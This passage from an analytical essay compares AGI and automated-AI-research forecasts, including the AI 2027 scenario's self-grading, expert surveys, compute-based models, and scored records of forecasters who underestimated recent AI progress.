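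Several simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also ran their full model and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate of AI's contribution. The median date in those simulations was February 2027, or somewhat later if they also had to match a small contribution in May. Most of these methods use data from Anthropic or surveys of its staff. If Anthropic's progress was unusual, or METR misjudged it, most of the dates would be wrong together.

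Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little under 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting. He argues that METR's report should not have surprised anyone who had followed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying. This is a fair criticism of the size of the November revision, because a forecaster who moves a forecast by three years because of one report either gave too little weight to the earlier evidence or is now giving too much to the report.

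Other forecasters have changed their minds at the same times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks people who made at least two forecasts. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier. In 2025, several moved them later, and everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The chart treats loosely similar definitions of AGI as the same. Still, forecasters who revise their dates together are probably reacting to the same news or to one another, so ten forecasters moving their dates earlier in one spring is much weaker evidence than ten independent judgements.

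### Comparing the 2027 and 2050 forecasts

The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050. Much of the gap comes from how the two milestones are defined. The institute's AGI must cover every mainly non-physical occupation and be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. The AI Futures Project's milestone covers only AI research, and the system can be extremely expensive and need not be on sale.

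Suppose a forecaster agrees completely with the AI Futures Project about the technology. She might expect the following dates.

| Event | Date |
| --- | --- |
| A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2027 |
| AI outperforms strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | End of 2029 |
| Such a system is on sale at an acceptable price | End of 2030 |
| Most of the panel agree that it exists | End of 2032 |
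| The same, if governments halt frontier development for ten years | End of 2042 |

If she thinks such a halt is 60% likely, her median answer to the institute's question is the end of 2042. She can answer 2027 to one organisation and 2042 to the other without contradicting herself. The lags and the 60% are invented, but none of them is extreme, and together they account for 15 of the 23 years.

The other eight years reflect disagreement about the technology. The institute's experts answered in April and May, before METR's report, and they expected slower progress even in the near term. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2030. The figures Naam cites imply that AI could complete six- to nine-hour tasks at that success rate by November 2026. If the experts' expectations for 2050 rest partly on slower near-term progress, they should now give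 an earlier date.

### How methods and incentives affect the dates

Forecast dates can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. AI Impacts does not know why it is 56 years later. People asked about occupations may picture a surgeon or a priest and imagine obstacles they overlook when thinking about tasks in general. Whatever the reason, many respondents cannot have had a settled view that both questions measured.

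The survey's trend is more informative than either date, because AI Impacts has asked a similar task question each time. The median forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio notes that staff of frontier companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences the survey samples from.

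Volunteer crowds can change their forecasts even faster. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, Metaculus users once moved their expected date for a weak form of AGI from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. Their question required a single system that could, among other things, explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An AI could transform office work without anyone checking whether it can explore those rooms.

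Some forecasters extrapolate from AI companies' revenue. At the end of 2025, frontier AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate they would earn $100 trillion a year, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this method some weight but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off. It also leaves open how much revenue would indicate AGI.

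The people most motivated to publish a date often have a reason to prefer an early or a late one, which could bias their forecasts. Company leaders need investors to believe that enormous spending will soon pay off. The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to pause or slow frontier development, and called for this in the same article that gave its November dates. A critic who has spent years calling AI overrated has a reputation to protect. These incentives don't show that anyone is wrong.

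### How forecasts based on computing power have fared

The oldest numerical forecasts compare computers with the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted it for 2029 since 1999. Legg has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028 since 2001, so his 65% estimate in November was a modest change.

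Moravec's first date was far too early, and the others' dates have not arrived. The AI Futures Project considers this record surprisingly good, which is generous to Moravec and premature for the others. But a forecast for the late 2020s seemed eccentric in 2001 and now seems reasonable to many specialists, so extrapolating computing power at least led Kurzweil and Legg to a plausible decade.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the compute needed to train a system comparable to the human brain, and gave a median estimate of 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's later assessment that Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute. Her main error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she assumed. After five years at those rates,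 algorithms would be 243 times as efficient instead of 3.7 times, a 65-fold difference.

Her estimate came mainly from the 2020 study *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which tracked progress on an image-recognition task that researchers had already largely mastered. Progress on frontier AI turned out to be much faster. Tom Davidson of Forethought used the same approach to build a model whose original estimate for AGI was 2040. Compute and algorithmic efficiency have grown faster than the model assumed, and with the newer data its estimate is the late 2020s or early 2030s.

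### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario by how fast real events are moving compared with the events it described. A grade of 50% means they are moving half as fast as in the scenario. The first assessment, in early 2026, gave about 65%, and the August update gave 70–90%.

The scenario placed full coding automation at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. Both dates assume a constant pace, but in early 2026 the group expected slower growth in compute and staff to push the date to mid-2028.

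The grade depends on how the group averages its predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions in the first assessment were about compute. Averaging all 15 equally gave 75%, while averaging by category gave 58–66%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Progress had reached only 17% of the prediction for how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure closest to the scenario's central claim.

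That was a serious objection at the time, though the shortfall arose partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. Since then, the weakest measure has improved most. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario, based on the speed-up METR attributed to AI. Revenue is also ahead. The scenario projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

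The scenario's political forecasts have been less accurate. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which Lifland and colleagues say does not seem to have happened. They consider their forecast of how prominent AI would be in public opinion their biggest error, though they suspect they chose a poor measure of prominence.

The group's members expected progress to be slower than in the scenario, since their median forecasts were later than 2027. A grade below 100% therefore does not mean that they were too optimistic. Progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace was, if anything, faster than most of them had predicted in 2025.

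### Panels that expected too little

Other forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He has a stake in the answer because he wrote the 80,000 Hours article arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also scores his own forecasts and finds many of them too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals.

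| Who forecast | What they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis | Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Same | Score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, by end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Same | Score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
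| Same | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2025 | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by end of 2030 | 33% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters, in Todd | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
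| AI researchers, December 2024 | First solution by AI of a major unsolved mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The LiveCodeBench forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. AI passed the score experts forecast for 2030 five years early. The mathematics forecast was off by 28 years, and Todd himself had put a 7% chance on such a result by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw it, in a forecast Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

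Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether to expect the faster trend or the older, slower one, so he often picked something in between. He also misread low scores. If a model's score on a hard test doubles from 2% to 4%, two more doublings will take it to 16%, but someone who expects a gain of two points each time will predict 8%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

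Forecasters did better on AI's effects outside the laboratories. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large change in economic output or employment by now. But the 421 forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. Revenue has also grown faster than nearly everyone predicted.

### Company leaders and their deadlines

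Todd finds that company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly. As a rule of thumb, what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. That record is much better than their critics admit, but a threefold delay matters far more over longer periods. If the same ratio held, superintelligence forecast to arrive in five years could take 15.

The most important dated prediction from a company is Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, now only months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets this as AI that could carry on AI research without human help at least about as fast as people would. In October METR still found that AI was mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers. For the prediction to come true, the company would have to go from assistance to full automation within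 a few months, which seems unlikely even at its present pace. If powerful AI arrived a year or so late, that would fit Todd's rule and still be earlier than most forecasters expected.

### What short-term accuracy shows about superintelligence

Forecasters can predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be wrong about superintelligence. Half of the 421 forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI found that they predicted 2025 benchmark scores about as well as those who gave later dates. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

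One reason is that people who agree about benchmark scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil's view is compatible with fast-rising benchmark scores because he thinks they are a poor measure of how close AI is to replacing people.

Evidence favors one school of forecasters over another only if the two gave it different probabilities. For example, someone might find a school that expects fast AI progress and one that expects slow progress equally credible. If the fast school had given a 60% chance to the test scores of 2025 and the slow school 50%, those scores would raise the fast school's credibility only from 50% to 55%. If the fast school had given a 10% chance to AI solving a famous mathematics problem by 2026 and the slow school 2%, a solution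 by then would raise the fast school's credibility from 50% to 83%, even though both schools had thought it unlikely.

But the mathematics result also shows that researchers misjudged the order in which AI would acquire its abilities. In the AI Impacts survey, they expected machines to outperform people at every task in 2042, but not to solve a problem of this kind until 2054. AI solved one first, while OpenAI's coding agents were still failing at most attempts to launch a training run. The mathematics result came 28 years early, but that doesn't mean everything else will too.

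As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself, because it has happened at most once and people disagree about whether it has happened at all. In the Cybernews survey, 22% of researchers said AGI already existed, and 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Even a perfect record of forecasting benchmark results would not show which group is right.

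Forecasts of automated AI research are easier to test, because the schools disagree about what will happen in the next two years. If AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2028 and nobody has deliberately slowed them down, the AI Futures Project's November forecast will clearly have been wrong. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, forecasters who expected decades of gradual progress will have to explain why it does not quickly lead to superintelligence.
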